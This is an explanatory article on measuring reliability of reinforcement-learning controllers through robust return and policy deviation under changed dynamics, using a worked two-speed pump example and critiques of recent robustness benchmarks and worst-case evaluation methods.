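# Robust return and policy deviation as measures of reliability for reinforcement-learning controllers

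## Controllers, changing dynamics and what reliability means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a walking robot, a swarm of small drones or the voltage in a power grid. The program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many rounds shifts towards actions that score higher. Most of this training usually happens in a simulator, since real hardware is slow and breaks. The finished controller then runs on a real machine that the simulator only approximates. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch the reality gap. Even a perfect simulator would not be enough, because conditions change during use. A robot may pick up a heavier load, a floor may get wet or a motor may weaken.

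Two measures help engineers judge whether a controller will remain reliable when conditions change. The first is the return, or total reward, that the unchanged controller collects when the machine or its surroundings behave differently. The lowest return over a set of possible changes is called the worst-case or robust return. The second measure, policy deviation, is a distance between the controller's normal policy and a policy associated with the changed conditions, though researchers differ over which two policies to compare.

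### The Markov decision process

Both numbers are defined within the theory of Markov decision processes, which divides a control task into time steps. At each step the system is in some state, which includes everything about the system that affects what can happen next. For a robot, the state is the angles and speeds of its joints. The controller picks an action, and the transition kernel, which engineers also call the dynamics, gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state. The controller also receives a reward $r$ at each step, a number that scores the step.

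A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a controller is a policy running on a computer. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also allows policies that depend on the system's whole history. The simplest policies, which are also the easiest to deploy, always take the same action in the same state.

Run a policy and the rewards come in one after another. Their sum, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, is the return. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1; at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Chance enters through the kernel and sometimes through the policy, so the return varies from run to run, and most of the theory concerns its average, the expected return:

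$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all runs that policy $\pi$ can produce under kernel $P$, each weighted by its probability.

The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return of a run that starts there. The Bellman equation expresses this value recursively, as the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted expected value of the state that follows.

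$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

This formula depends on both the policy and the kernel $P$. A controller's return can therefore fall while its behaviour stays the same in every state, because $P$ is no longer the kernel it trained on. The training kernel is called the nominal dynamics, and any other kernel is called perturbed dynamics.

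### A pump with two speeds

Take a pump that a controller can run fast or slow. It has two states, working and broken, and it starts out working.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Fast | 1 | Broken with probability $p = 0.02$, otherwise working |
| Working | Slow | 0.8 | Working |
| Broken | Either | 0 | Broken |

Let $V$ be the value of a working pump under the policy "always fast", with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first step earns 1. Afterwards the pump still works with probability $1 - p$ and is worth $V$ again; otherwise it is worth nothing. So $V = 1 + 0.9(1-p)V$, and

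$$V_{\text{fast}} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9(1 - p)} = \frac{1}{0.118} = 8.47$$

Running slow gives $V = 0.8 + 0.9V$, so $V_{\text{slow}} = 0.8/0.1 = 8.0$. Under the nominal dynamics, running fast returns about 6 percent more. Running slow occasionally does not help, because one slow step followed by running fast forever returns only $0.8 + 0.9 \times 8.47 = 8.43$. In a Markov decision process, a policy is optimal if no single-step change improves it.

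The fast pump's return of 8.47 is an average over very different outcomes. A fast pump earns 1 if it breaks in its first step and close to 10 if it lasts, while a slow pump always earns 8.0. About 26 in 100 fast pumps break within fifteen steps and so earn less than a slow one.

### What can change after training

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between controller and machine. Its benchmark of more than sixty simulated control tasks can disturb what the controller observes, the action on its way to the machine, or the environment itself. It divides environment disturbances into shifts inside the machine, such as a robot's torso length changing from 0.3 to 0.5, and disturbances outside it, such as wind or a change in friction. Both kinds replace the nominal kernel with a perturbed one.

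Weakened parts fit this scheme less neatly. Gu and colleagues count a malfunction that alters a command before execution as a disturbance of the action, but mathematically it can also count as a change of dynamics. Suppose a motor delivers only 70 percent of the torque that the controller commands. Command $a$ now has the effect that $0.7a$ used to have, so the perturbed kernel is $P'(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, 0.7a)$. This rewriting works only if the distortion depends on nothing beyond the current state and command. If the motor weakens as it heats up, the temperature has to become part of the state. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a single notion of disturbance that covers actuator faults, control noise and perturbations from the environment.

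Sensor noise differs from a change in dynamics because the physics stays the same and the controller acts on a false reading of the state. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains why a remedy for one may not work for the other. A smooth policy helps against corrupted readings because a small error in the input changes the action only slightly. When the dynamics change, the controller has the true state and chooses its action before the perturbation acts, so smoothness guarantees nothing. In the pump example, a sensor that reports a working pump as broken leaves $p$ unchanged, while a worn bearing raises $p$ without affecting the sensor. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies sensor error alone. It fixes a tolerable loss of value and computes how far the observation model can drift before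 the loss exceeds that limit.

Many controllers observe only part of the state, and one with memory may detect a change in dynamics from its sequence of observations, a possibility that Schott and colleagues note for recurrent networks. A controller without memory that observes the true state has no such cue, so its action probabilities in each state stay the same however the transition kernel changes.

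A controller may also fail when the sensors and dynamics match those in training, because its reward left something out. A pump rewarded only for throughput will run fast even where the owner's main worry is a flood. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, call this specification deviation and distinguish it from environment deviation. They consider a buyer who must accept or reject a vendor's controller without access to its internals. The buyer first tests it without added noise against the buyer's own goals and safety limits, and counts any failure as specification deviation. The buyer then adds noise to the readings and actions. Classifying every failure in the first test this way is somewhat too strong, since a badly trained controller with a good reward would fail it as well.

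*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on teams of cooperating controllers, in settings that included robot hands, quadrotors, traffic signals and voltage control. Policies that withstood noise in every member's actions could still fail when only one member's observations were noisy. Teams can fail in ways that a single controller cannot, but the result is still a reason to distrust any robustness score reported without the kind of disturbance used to measure it.

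### How far apart two distributions are

A change in dynamics can be measured as the distance between two probability distributions over next states, and a change in policy as the distance between two distributions over actions. The same distance measures apply to both. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) defines the three most common in this field and gives their ranges.

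Total variation distance is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Some authors leave out the half, which doubles every value. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. It can be infinite, and swapping the two distributions generally changes it, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. Wasserstein distance also requires a measure of how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

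Suppose wear raises the fast pump's chance of breaking from 0.02 to 0.10. The next-state probabilities for "working" and "broken" go from (0.98, 0.02) to (0.90, 0.10), and the total variation distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08$. Kullback–Leibler divergence, in natural logarithms, is 0.051 with the new pump's distribution first and 0.084 with the worn pump's first. Wasserstein distance is 0.08 if the two states lie one unit apart and 0.40 if they lie five units apart.

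For the new pump, the total variation between running fast and running slow is only 0.02, but the divergence from fast to slow is infinite because the pump can produce an outcome when it runs fast that has zero probability when it runs slow.

Two policies can be far apart under one distance and close under another. Suppose one policy always commands 1,000 revolutions per minute and another always commands 1,001. Their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and their Wasserstein distance is also 1. If the second policy commanded 3,000 instead, the total variation distance would still be 1, but the Wasserstein distance would be 2,000. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (Madras and Sezer, 2010) gives an example of the opposite case, a distribution that puts probability $1/n$ on the number $n$ and the rest on 0. As $n$ grows, its total variation distance from a distribution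 that always gives 0 shrinks towards 0, while its Wasserstein distance stays at $n \times 1/n = 1$. A rare but very large deviation can therefore have almost no effect on total variation distance and still have a substantial effect on Wasserstein distance. If there is a limit to how far apart outcomes can be, Wasserstein distance is at most that limit times the total variation distance, so it must also shrink towards 0 when total variation distance does.

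### Stability, robustness, resilience, reliability

Researchers have never agreed on a name for the property these numbers are supposed to measure. *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience* (Pullum, 2022) searched the literature up to October 2020 and narrowed 16,015 results to 248 papers: 76 on stability, 169 on robustness and 3 on resilience. Several papers used "stability" and "robustness" interchangeably, and "resilience" often meant robustness. Of the 85 measures taken during training, 75 used reward or score. Forty-one of the quantitative papers addressed changes in the operating environment, but only five addressed errors or failures in operation.

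By Pullum's own definitions, a learning algorithm is stable if a small change in the training data yields a similar model. A trained model is robust if it performs well both under ordinary conditions and under unusual ones that strain its designers' assumptions.

Later work distinguishes resilience from robustness and uses it to mean recovery. Li and colleagues define robustness as the expected return while a disturbance is acting, and resilience as the expected return after it stops, starting from the state in which it left the system. Both are averages over disturbances, not worst cases. A power grid shows robustness when it keeps running through a voltage fluctuation and resilience when it recovers from a blackout. Li and colleagues found that some systems recovered from odd starting positions but failed under a persistent push, while others did the reverse. The pump has no resilience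 under any policy because a broken pump is worth 0 whatever the controller does, so a policy can only make breaking less likely.

The meaning of "stability" varies even more. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) test a controller that relieves overloaded power lines. They corrupt its input data and record how much reward it loses and how many of its decisions change. They use the number of changed decisions to measure stability, following an international standard that defines the term as outputs staying consistent when inputs vary. The two measures are close to return under perturbation and policy deviation, but only the data about the grid changes, not the grid itself. In *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), stability is one component of resilience and measures sensitivity to a rewording of the agent's instructions.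 Because papers use the word so differently, their formulas are a better guide to what they measure than the term itself.

In an older technical sense, used in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019), reliability means low variability and worst outcomes that are only mildly bad, whether during training, between training runs or between repeated runs of one finished policy. By that definition, the problem with the fast pump is that 26 in 100 earn less than a slow one, even before the dynamics change.

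Engineering standards define reliability differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, adopts an international definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. GS and colleagues measure this kind of reliability as the share of runs in which the controller reaches its goal without exceeding its safety budget.

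The same idea applies to the pump if the goal is that it still works after 100 steps. A slow pump always meets this goal, while a fast one meets it with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13 percent, even though the fast pump has the higher expected return. Discounting explains much of this discrepancy. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward fifty steps away is worth about half a percent of an immediate one, so a breakdown at step fifty, the average life of a fast pump, barely reduces the return.

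## Measuring return when the dynamics change

The pump's return follows from a formula, so its owner can calculate how far wear will lower it. Nobody has such a formula for a walking robot, so a tester has to estimate its return from trial runs, usually in a simulator. The estimate depends on several choices that papers seldom report alongside the score.

The tester first freezes the policy so that it cannot keep learning during the test, then chooses which physical parameters to vary, such as mass or friction, and a range for each. The tester picks values within those ranges on a regular grid or at random, and each combination of values defines one perturbed transition kernel. The controller runs for a number of episodes under each kernel, where an episode is one run from a starting position to a time limit or a failure. The average of the episode returns estimates the perturbed return for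 that kernel. Most of the experiments below add up an episode's rewards without discounting. The tester then has to reduce the averages for all the kernels to something that people can compare.

### Several summaries of one list

Suppose the pump's owner believes that wear could put the fast pump's chance of breaking, $p$, anywhere between 0 and 0.04. The fast pump's return is $1/(0.1 + 0.9p)$, and the slow pump earns 8.00 whatever $p$ is. On a grid of five points, $p = 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03$ and $0.04$, the fast pump earns 10.00, 9.17, 8.47, 7.87 and 7.35.

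| Summary over the grid | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed return at one point, $p = 0.04$ | 7.35 | 8.00 |
| Mean | 8.58 | 8.00 |
| Median (50th percentile) | 8.47 | 8.00 |
| 25th percentile | 7.87 | 8.00 |
| Minimum | 7.35 | 8.00 |
| Largest drop from the nominal return | 1.12 (13%) | 0 |

The fast pump has the better mean and median, but the slow pump does better on every other summary. The choice of test range matters as much as the choice of summary. If the owner tests from 0 to 0.10 in steps of 0.02, the fast pump's mean falls to 7.23 and the slow pump does better on the mean too, although neither pump has changed.

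The minimum estimates the robust return if the grid represents the uncertainty set well. The mean depends on how the tester spaces the points, because the spacing determines how much weight each kind of dynamics gets. The drop from nominal is the easiest summary to misread, because a useless controller can score perfectly on it. For example, a pump that never switches on earns 0 under all dynamics, so its drop is also 0.

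A curve of return against the size of the perturbation keeps more of the information than any single number. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, define one such curve, which they call ρ-robustness. They vary two parameters, such as mass and friction, on a square grid with the nominal dynamics at its centre. For each distance $\rho$ from the centre they take the lowest average return among the cells at that distance:

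$$\rho\text{-robustness}(\pi) = \min_{(i,j)\,\in\,G_\rho} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,P_{i,j}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $P_{i,j}$ is the kernel in cell $(i,j)$, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of an episode of $T$ steps, and $G_\rho$ is the set of cells whose larger offset from the centre, horizontal or vertical, is $\rho$ grid steps. At $\rho = 0$ the formula gives the nominal return. On an 11-by-11 grid, $\rho = 1$ covers the 8 cells around the centre and $\rho = 5$ covers the 40 cells on the outer edge.

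Since $G_\rho$ is a ring and not a filled square, the value can rise with distance. One controller that balanced a pole on a cart scored 236 at distance 4 and 247 at distance 5. To get the robust return over the whole square, a reader has to take the lowest value at any distance. Distance also counts grid steps, which need not be equal in physical terms. In the paper's tests of a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, one step down from nominal friction multiplies it by 0.8 and one step up multiplies it by 1.5. (The paper's captions describe the tabulated values as averages over the perturbed environments, but the formula and the text around it specify the lowest average.)

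Chen and colleagues used the measure to compare PPO, a standard training algorithm, with a method that keeps the controller's learned estimate of state values smooth. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the new method with one setting of its parameters beat PPO at every distance, with returns of 6,985 against 6,340 at the centre and 4,223 against 4,005 at the edge. But its return also fell by a larger share of the nominal value between the centre and the edge, 40 percent against 37 percent for PPO. On this robot, the method improved the controller's return overall but did not make it less sensitive to changes in mass and friction.

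The Go2 results are a stronger warning against testing too narrow a range of dynamics. The setting chosen as best in the paper for the bounding gait scored 14.2, 13.6 and 11.6 at distances 0, 1 and 2, ahead of PPO each time. At distance 3 it scored 3.1, while PPO scored 9.0. Anyone who had tested only up to distance 2 would have preferred this controller to PPO and missed its failure one grid step later.

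### A benchmark in which the winner changes

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) introduced a standard version of this test, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which uses robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Its hardest setting varies three parameters at once, which for Ant are the masses of the torso and the two front legs. Each parameter value applies in every state, so the uncertainty sets are not rectangular, meaning that the kernel cannot err independently in each state. The researchers trained controllers for five robots with five methods, using ten random seeds per method. A seed starts the random number generator, so ten seeds give ten different controllers. Each controller then ran five episodes at every grid point.

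TD3, the baseline, is a standard algorithm trained only on the nominal dynamics. Domain randomization trains on many randomly drawn versions of the dynamics and aims for a high average return. The other three methods train against an adversary. In M2TD3 the adversary sets the physical parameters, in RARL it pushes on the robot's body, and in NR-MDP it alters the robot's commands.

Raw returns differ enormously between robots, so Zouitine and colleagues rescaled each method's return $v$ before averaging:

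$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\left|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}\right|}$$

| Method | Minimum over the grid | Mean over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 has the highest worst-case score, and domain randomization has the highest average score. RARL does better than TD3 in the worst case but worse on average. The formula sets TD3's score to 0 and M2TD3's to 1 wherever M2TD3 does better than TD3, so only the other rows are informative. The two columns use different units, so domain randomization's 1.68 cannot be compared with M2TD3's 1.00 in the other column.

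The raw returns for Ant show the tradeoff more clearly. Domain randomization had an average return of 7,501 and a return of 20 at its worst grid point, while M2TD3 had an average of 5,577 and a worst of 2,323. Someone who doesn't expect the worst combination of masses to occur would give up about a quarter of the average return by choosing M2TD3.

The evidence for the change of winner is very strong on Ant, where M2TD3's minimum score was 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, and domain randomization's was 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.16. M2TD3's lead on the minimum is suggestive on Walker, a two-legged robot. On the other three robots the gap is well within the noise, and on one of them domain randomization is slightly ahead. The noisiest result is for a humanoid that has to stand up from the floor. M2TD3 improved on TD3 there by 7,324 points, but with a standard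 deviation of 24,317 across seeds, which converts to a score of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 3.32. This robot accounts for 0.19 of the 0.48 gap between the two methods in the table's first column. Domain randomization's lead on the mean is firmer, since it is clear on three of the five robots. Zouitine and colleagues warn that high variance prevents statistical conclusions in many of the environments.

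Ant's torso mass is 0.33 in the nominal dynamics and ranges from 0.1 to 3.0 in the test, so about 92 percent of the range is heavier than nominal. The mean return over a uniform grid therefore mostly reflects performance on overweight robots. That may suit someone who expects heavy loads, but it is not an average over the conditions that a typical robot meets.

### Which disturbances, and how large

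Benchmarks published since RRLS disturb far more than body masses and friction. Gu and colleagues warn that the chosen disturbance sizes can significantly affect algorithms' scores. In their tests on a running robot, PPO's reward fell quickly as they increased the noise in the sensor readings or the commands (standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15), and it fell most when the controller had been trained without the noise. The same disturbance also did more harm when applied every 50 steps than every 100.

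The way values were chosen within a range also affected the measured return. Gu and colleagues used a large language model to pick false sensor readings for the Ant task, within fixed limits on the noise. PPO lost more reward than it did under uniform random noise with the same limits. This resembles the difference between mean and minimum return, because random noise mostly samples ordinary cases and an adversary looks for bad ones.

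These comparisons mainly concern sensor and command noise and use only three to five seeds, so they support the general warning better than any particular ranking. Many of them disturb the controller during training as well as testing, so their scores measure how well an algorithm learns under disturbance rather than the perturbed return of a finished controller. The ranges the benchmark uses when it changes the physics also need checking. One setting draws gravity between 9.81 and 19.82 metres per second squared, from normal to about double, so the robot is never lighter than nominal.

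Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, took a simpler approach with a method called RAPO. It trains a controller on a collection of simulators, gives more weight to those in which the controller does badly, and skews the predicted outcomes of each step towards bad ones. They tested it by scaling a walking robot's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal in steps of 0.1, with five seeds. Scales from 0.8 to 1.2 lay within the training range.

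Inside that range, RAPO and PPO earned similar returns. Outside it, PPO's return collapsed, domain randomization slowed the fall but didn't prevent it, and RAPO's return declined only modestly. The curves also showed two unexpected results that a single average would have hidden. Raising friction above nominal made no difference, and RAPO did better with inertia at 0.5 times nominal than at 0.6, even though 0.5 is the larger change.

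Four one-parameter sweeps of eleven values each, sharing the nominal point, need 41 settings, while a full grid would need 14,641. But the sweeps include no robot that is both heavy and weak. Halving a robot's torque at nominal mass halves its torque per kilogram. If its mass is also 1.5 times nominal, its torque per kilogram falls to a third of the nominal value, a condition that none of the four sweeps reaches.

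Kim and Sreenath's second experiment changed several things at once. A small drone had to carry a hanging load along a set path. The load and cable were both twice the training maximum, and the random forces were stronger.

| Method | Crashes, harder test | Tracking error, harder test (cm) | Tracking error, training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
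| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO has the smallest tracking error and the fewest crashes in the harder test. Among the other methods, EPOpt, which trains on the worst share of sampled dynamics, has a smaller tracking error than domain randomization but more crashes. The error is averaged over successful flights only, so if a controller crashes on the hardest flights, its average excludes them. Returns have the same problem when a tester leaves out failed episodes. The crash rates also need some caution, because Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, which cannot produce rates of 12 or 16 percent. Even no crashes in 20 episodes would be weak evidence of a low crash rate.

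Tests on real hardware allow much less choice in how the dynamics change. Chen and colleagues strapped a weight of either 2 or 4 kilograms to a real Go2 robot and made it trot at three speeds with each. Their controller moved more smoothly than PPO's in all six tests but held the commanded speed better in only three. They reported smoothness and speed error rather than return, so the hardware results do not directly check the simulated ρ-robustness figures.

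### How a search can miss the worst point

The minimum return over a grid can miss lower returns between the grid points. Suppose the pump vibrates badly when its fluid is between 1.02 and 1.08 times as thick as normal, and that this raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.30. The fast pump's return in that band is $1/0.37 = 2.70$. A sweep from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1 skips the band and gives a return of 8.47 at every point. Random sampling needs many draws to find the band reliably, because the band covers only 6 percent of the range. Eleven draws miss it about half the time, and fifty draws miss it about 5 percent of the time.

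Kim and Sreenath object that methods that approximate robustness with a finite set of sampled models may miss a worst case between the samples. The same objection applies to their own sweep, which also tests only isolated points. They argue that a denser sweep of the controller's value estimates shows no blind spots, but those estimates are predictions by a network that trained with the controller, and a wrong prediction between the tested points would go unnoticed.

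An alternative is to search for the dynamics under which the controller does worst. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, did this inside a training method, IWOCS. It trains a controller, finds the worst dynamics for it, trains another controller for those dynamics, and repeats, combining the controllers as it goes. They searched either by evaluating every point on a grid or by using CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that scatters trial points, keeps those where the controller does worst, and moves and reshapes the next scatter towards them.

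Over eleven test settings with two or three varied parameters, the grid version averaged 2.04 and the CMA-ES version 1.88 on the scale RRLS uses, so the more sophisticated search did not improve the average. It is unclear from this comparison whether the grid missed anything, because the final scores also came from a grid. Both training and testing would have missed a narrow band of bad dynamics between grid points.

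The main drawback of grids is the number of simulations they require. Testing ten values per parameter takes 100 simulations for two parameters and 1,000 for three, even if each combination is run only once. RRLS lets a tester change the masses of 13 parts of Ant, and a grid over all of them would need ten trillion simulations. CMA-ES can still search a space with that many parameters, but it isn't guaranteed to find the lowest return.

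The worst point may not be an extreme combination of parameter values, so testing only those combinations would save effort but could miss it. In all ten IWOCS runs on the humanoid, the first search found the worst point at parameter values of 7.21 and 14.41. The ranges in RRLS's version of this task end at 8 and 16, so the worst point was one grid step below the maximum of each range.

The rescaled scores in the IWOCS results also mean little outside their own table. The grid version scored 6.52 and 4.94 in two settings with a hopping robot because the formula divides by M2TD3's improvement over TD3, which was very small there. Without those two settings, its average falls from 2.04 to 1.22. Domain randomization scored 0.61 on the three-parameter Ant task in this comparison and 0.06 in RRLS, although both papers base the task on the same earlier benchmark and train for five million steps.

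### Why an estimated minimum comes out too low

Missing the worst point makes the reported minimum too high. Chance pushes it the other way. Each average on the grid is a little too high or too low, and taking the lowest one favours points where the controller was unlucky. For noisy averages $\hat{R}_1, \dots, \hat{R}_n$ of the true perturbed returns $R_1, \dots, R_n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \hat{R}_i\right] \le \min_i R_i$$

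The pump shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a tester varies room temperature and mains voltage on a ten-by-ten grid, and neither affects return. The fast pump's true return is then 8.47 in all 100 cells. Single runs have a standard deviation of 2.35, so an average over 100 runs in a cell has a standard error of 0.24. The lowest of the 100 averages will typically be about 7.85. The slow pump's return is always exactly 8.00, so after 10,000 runs the test will usually rank it first on worst-case return, although the fast pump is better in every cell.

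This bias grows with the noise in each controller's returns, so it does not cancel when a tester compares two controllers. The more erratic controller's minimum is underestimated by more. Preferring steadier controllers may be reasonable, but the tester should express that preference through a deliberately chosen measure of spread. The bias also distorts ρ-robustness. If all cells in a ring were equally hard, the lowest of 8 averages would fall about 1.4 standard errors below the true value, and the lowest of 40 about 2.2. Part of the curve's decline towards the edge of the grid can therefore result from the larger number of cells in the outer rings.

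The lowest average from the first round of tests is, on average, below the true minimum on the grid, so a second round helps. The tester runs fresh episodes at the apparent worst point and reports only the new average. This is an unbiased estimate of the return at that point, but another point on the grid may be worse, so on average the new figure is either correct or too high. Together, the two figures give a rough bracket for the true minimum. Running more episodes per point narrows the bracket. Spreading the same total number of episodes over more points widens it but reduces the risk of missing a range of dynamics where return is low.

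Reporting only the best of several settings can also make a method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues ran their method with five settings on the cart and pole and PPO with one, using four seeds for each. At the edge of the grid, the five settings scored 215, 357, 143, 314 and 250, against PPO's 223. They highlight the 357, which is about 60 percent above PPO. But two of the five settings did worse than PPO, and the scores jump up and down as the setting increases, which looks much like noise between seeds. Choosing the setting on one set of runs and reporting its score on another would remove the advantage of five tries.

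### Separating perturbations from luck

A return may be low under changed dynamics because the change worsened the controller's performance, because that training run produced a poor controller, or because the episode happened to go badly. Chan and colleagues measure the last two effects without changing the dynamics. They measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk with the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst few percent of outcomes. For new fast pumps, the worst 5 percent of runs average a return of 1.7.

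Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, concentrate on repeated runs of one policy. They propose ranking policies by a lower confidence bound,

$$\text{LCB}(\pi) = \text{mean return} - \alpha \times \text{spread}$$

where the user picks $\alpha$ according to how much steadiness is worth. At $\alpha = 0$ the measure is the ordinary average return. Despite its name, the bound does not come with a stated level of confidence. For the spread they prefer the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their own median, because a few outliers hardly affect it.

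Each finished policy was run 256 times with the same kind of noise as in training, and this was repeated for ten seeds. On Ant with noisy commands, policies from two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, had median deviations of 108 and 119. Policies from evolution strategies, which adjust a policy's parameters at random and keep the changes that work, had a median deviation of 0.87. These policies earned a lower average return, so the choice of $\alpha$ can determine which algorithm ranks first.

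Ignoring outliers is awkward in a test of reliability because the outliers are often the failures. Flageat and colleagues motivate their measure with a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85 percent of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. If each outcome had one fixed return, the median absolute deviation and the interquartile range would both be 0, because 85 percent of the breakfasts would have the same return.

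The same problem arises with the fast pump, whose median absolute deviation is only 0.25. With $\alpha = 1$ its bound is 8.22, above the slow pump's 8.00, even though about a quarter of fast pumps earn less than a slow one. With the standard deviation as the spread, the fast pump's bound is 6.12, well below the slow pump's. For machines that usually work and occasionally break, the standard deviation or the average of the worst few percent is the safer choice.

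None of these measures isolates the effect of a perturbation. To do that, the tester should run every seed's controller under both the nominal and the perturbed dynamics and compare each controller with itself. Suppose three controllers earn 100, 80 and 60 under nominal dynamics and 90, 70 and 50 with a heavier load. Comparing the two group averages gives a drop of 10 with a standard error of 16, so the drop can't be distinguished from variation between seeds. Comparing each controller with itself shows that every one lost exactly 10.

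The minimum return also depends on whether the tester averages over seeds before or after taking the minimum over loads. Suppose the controller from one seed earns 10 with a light load and 0 with a heavy one, and the controller from another seed earns 0 with the light load and 10 with the heavy one. Averaging over seeds first gives 5 under both loads, so the tester reports a minimum of 5. But the customer will receive only one of these controllers, and either one earns 0 under one of the loads.

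## Computing worst-case return in robust Markov decision processes

A tester with a simulator can only search for the dynamics under which a controller does worst. When a system has few enough states and actions to list, a computer can often calculate the worst case instead. The calculation needs an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the collection of transition kernels that the designer considers possible. A robust Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with such a set in place of a single kernel. The robust return of a policy $\pi$ is its lowest expected return over the set, and the robust control problem is to find the policy for which this lowest return is highest:

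$$R_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P), \qquad \max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi, P)$$

Researchers often describe the problem as a game against an imaginary adversary. The designer commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the kernel that gives that policy the lowest return. If the policy is randomized, the adversary knows the probability of each action but not which action will be drawn.

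### How the theory developed

The earliest paper in Grand-Clément's account of the field is by Satia and Lave (1973). They let the transition probabilities vary separately for each state and action, and noted a resemblance to Shapley's two-player stochastic games (1953). White and Eldeib (1994) described the possible probabilities with a finite list of linear inequalities, which suits statistical confidence limits, and gave new numerical methods for finding the policy with the best worst-case return. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) used a simpler description, an interval for each probability, and analyzed both the best and worst cases.

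In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, turned these special cases into a general theory. They showed that if the errors for each state and action are independent, the standard recursion for solving a Markov decision process still works and some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal. They also gave efficient ways to minimise over the possible errors for several kinds of uncertainty set, including sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) weakened the independence assumption so that errors for different actions in the same state could be linked. They also showed that without any such assumption, evaluating a single policy can be intractable.

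Much of the later work has focused on speed. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, solve problems of the 2013 type several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving the same problem with one known kernel. Computing time is therefore no longer a strong reason to ignore the worst case when the uncertainty set has the right structure.

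### The robust Bellman equation

The robust Bellman equation adds to the ordinary one a minimum over the next-state probabilities and, to find the best policy, a maximum over actions:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{P(\cdot \mid s,a)\, \in\, \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. To evaluate a given policy, the designer replaces the maximum with the policy's own action. A computer solves the equation by guessing a value for every state, putting the guesses into the right-hand side and repeating with the results. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

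Suppose the pump's owner knows only that a fast pump's chance of breaking, $p$, is between 0.01 and 0.05. A broken pump is worth 0, so the lowest return is always at $p = 0.05$, and each round replaces the estimate $V$ with $1 + 0.9 \times 0.95 \times V$. Starting from 0, the estimates for "always fast" are 1, 1.855, 2.586 and so on, converging to $1/0.145 = 6.90$. After 42 rounds the estimate is within 0.01 of that limit. The slow pump still returns 8.0, so running slow has the better worst-case return, although running fast was better at the nominal $p$ of 0.02.

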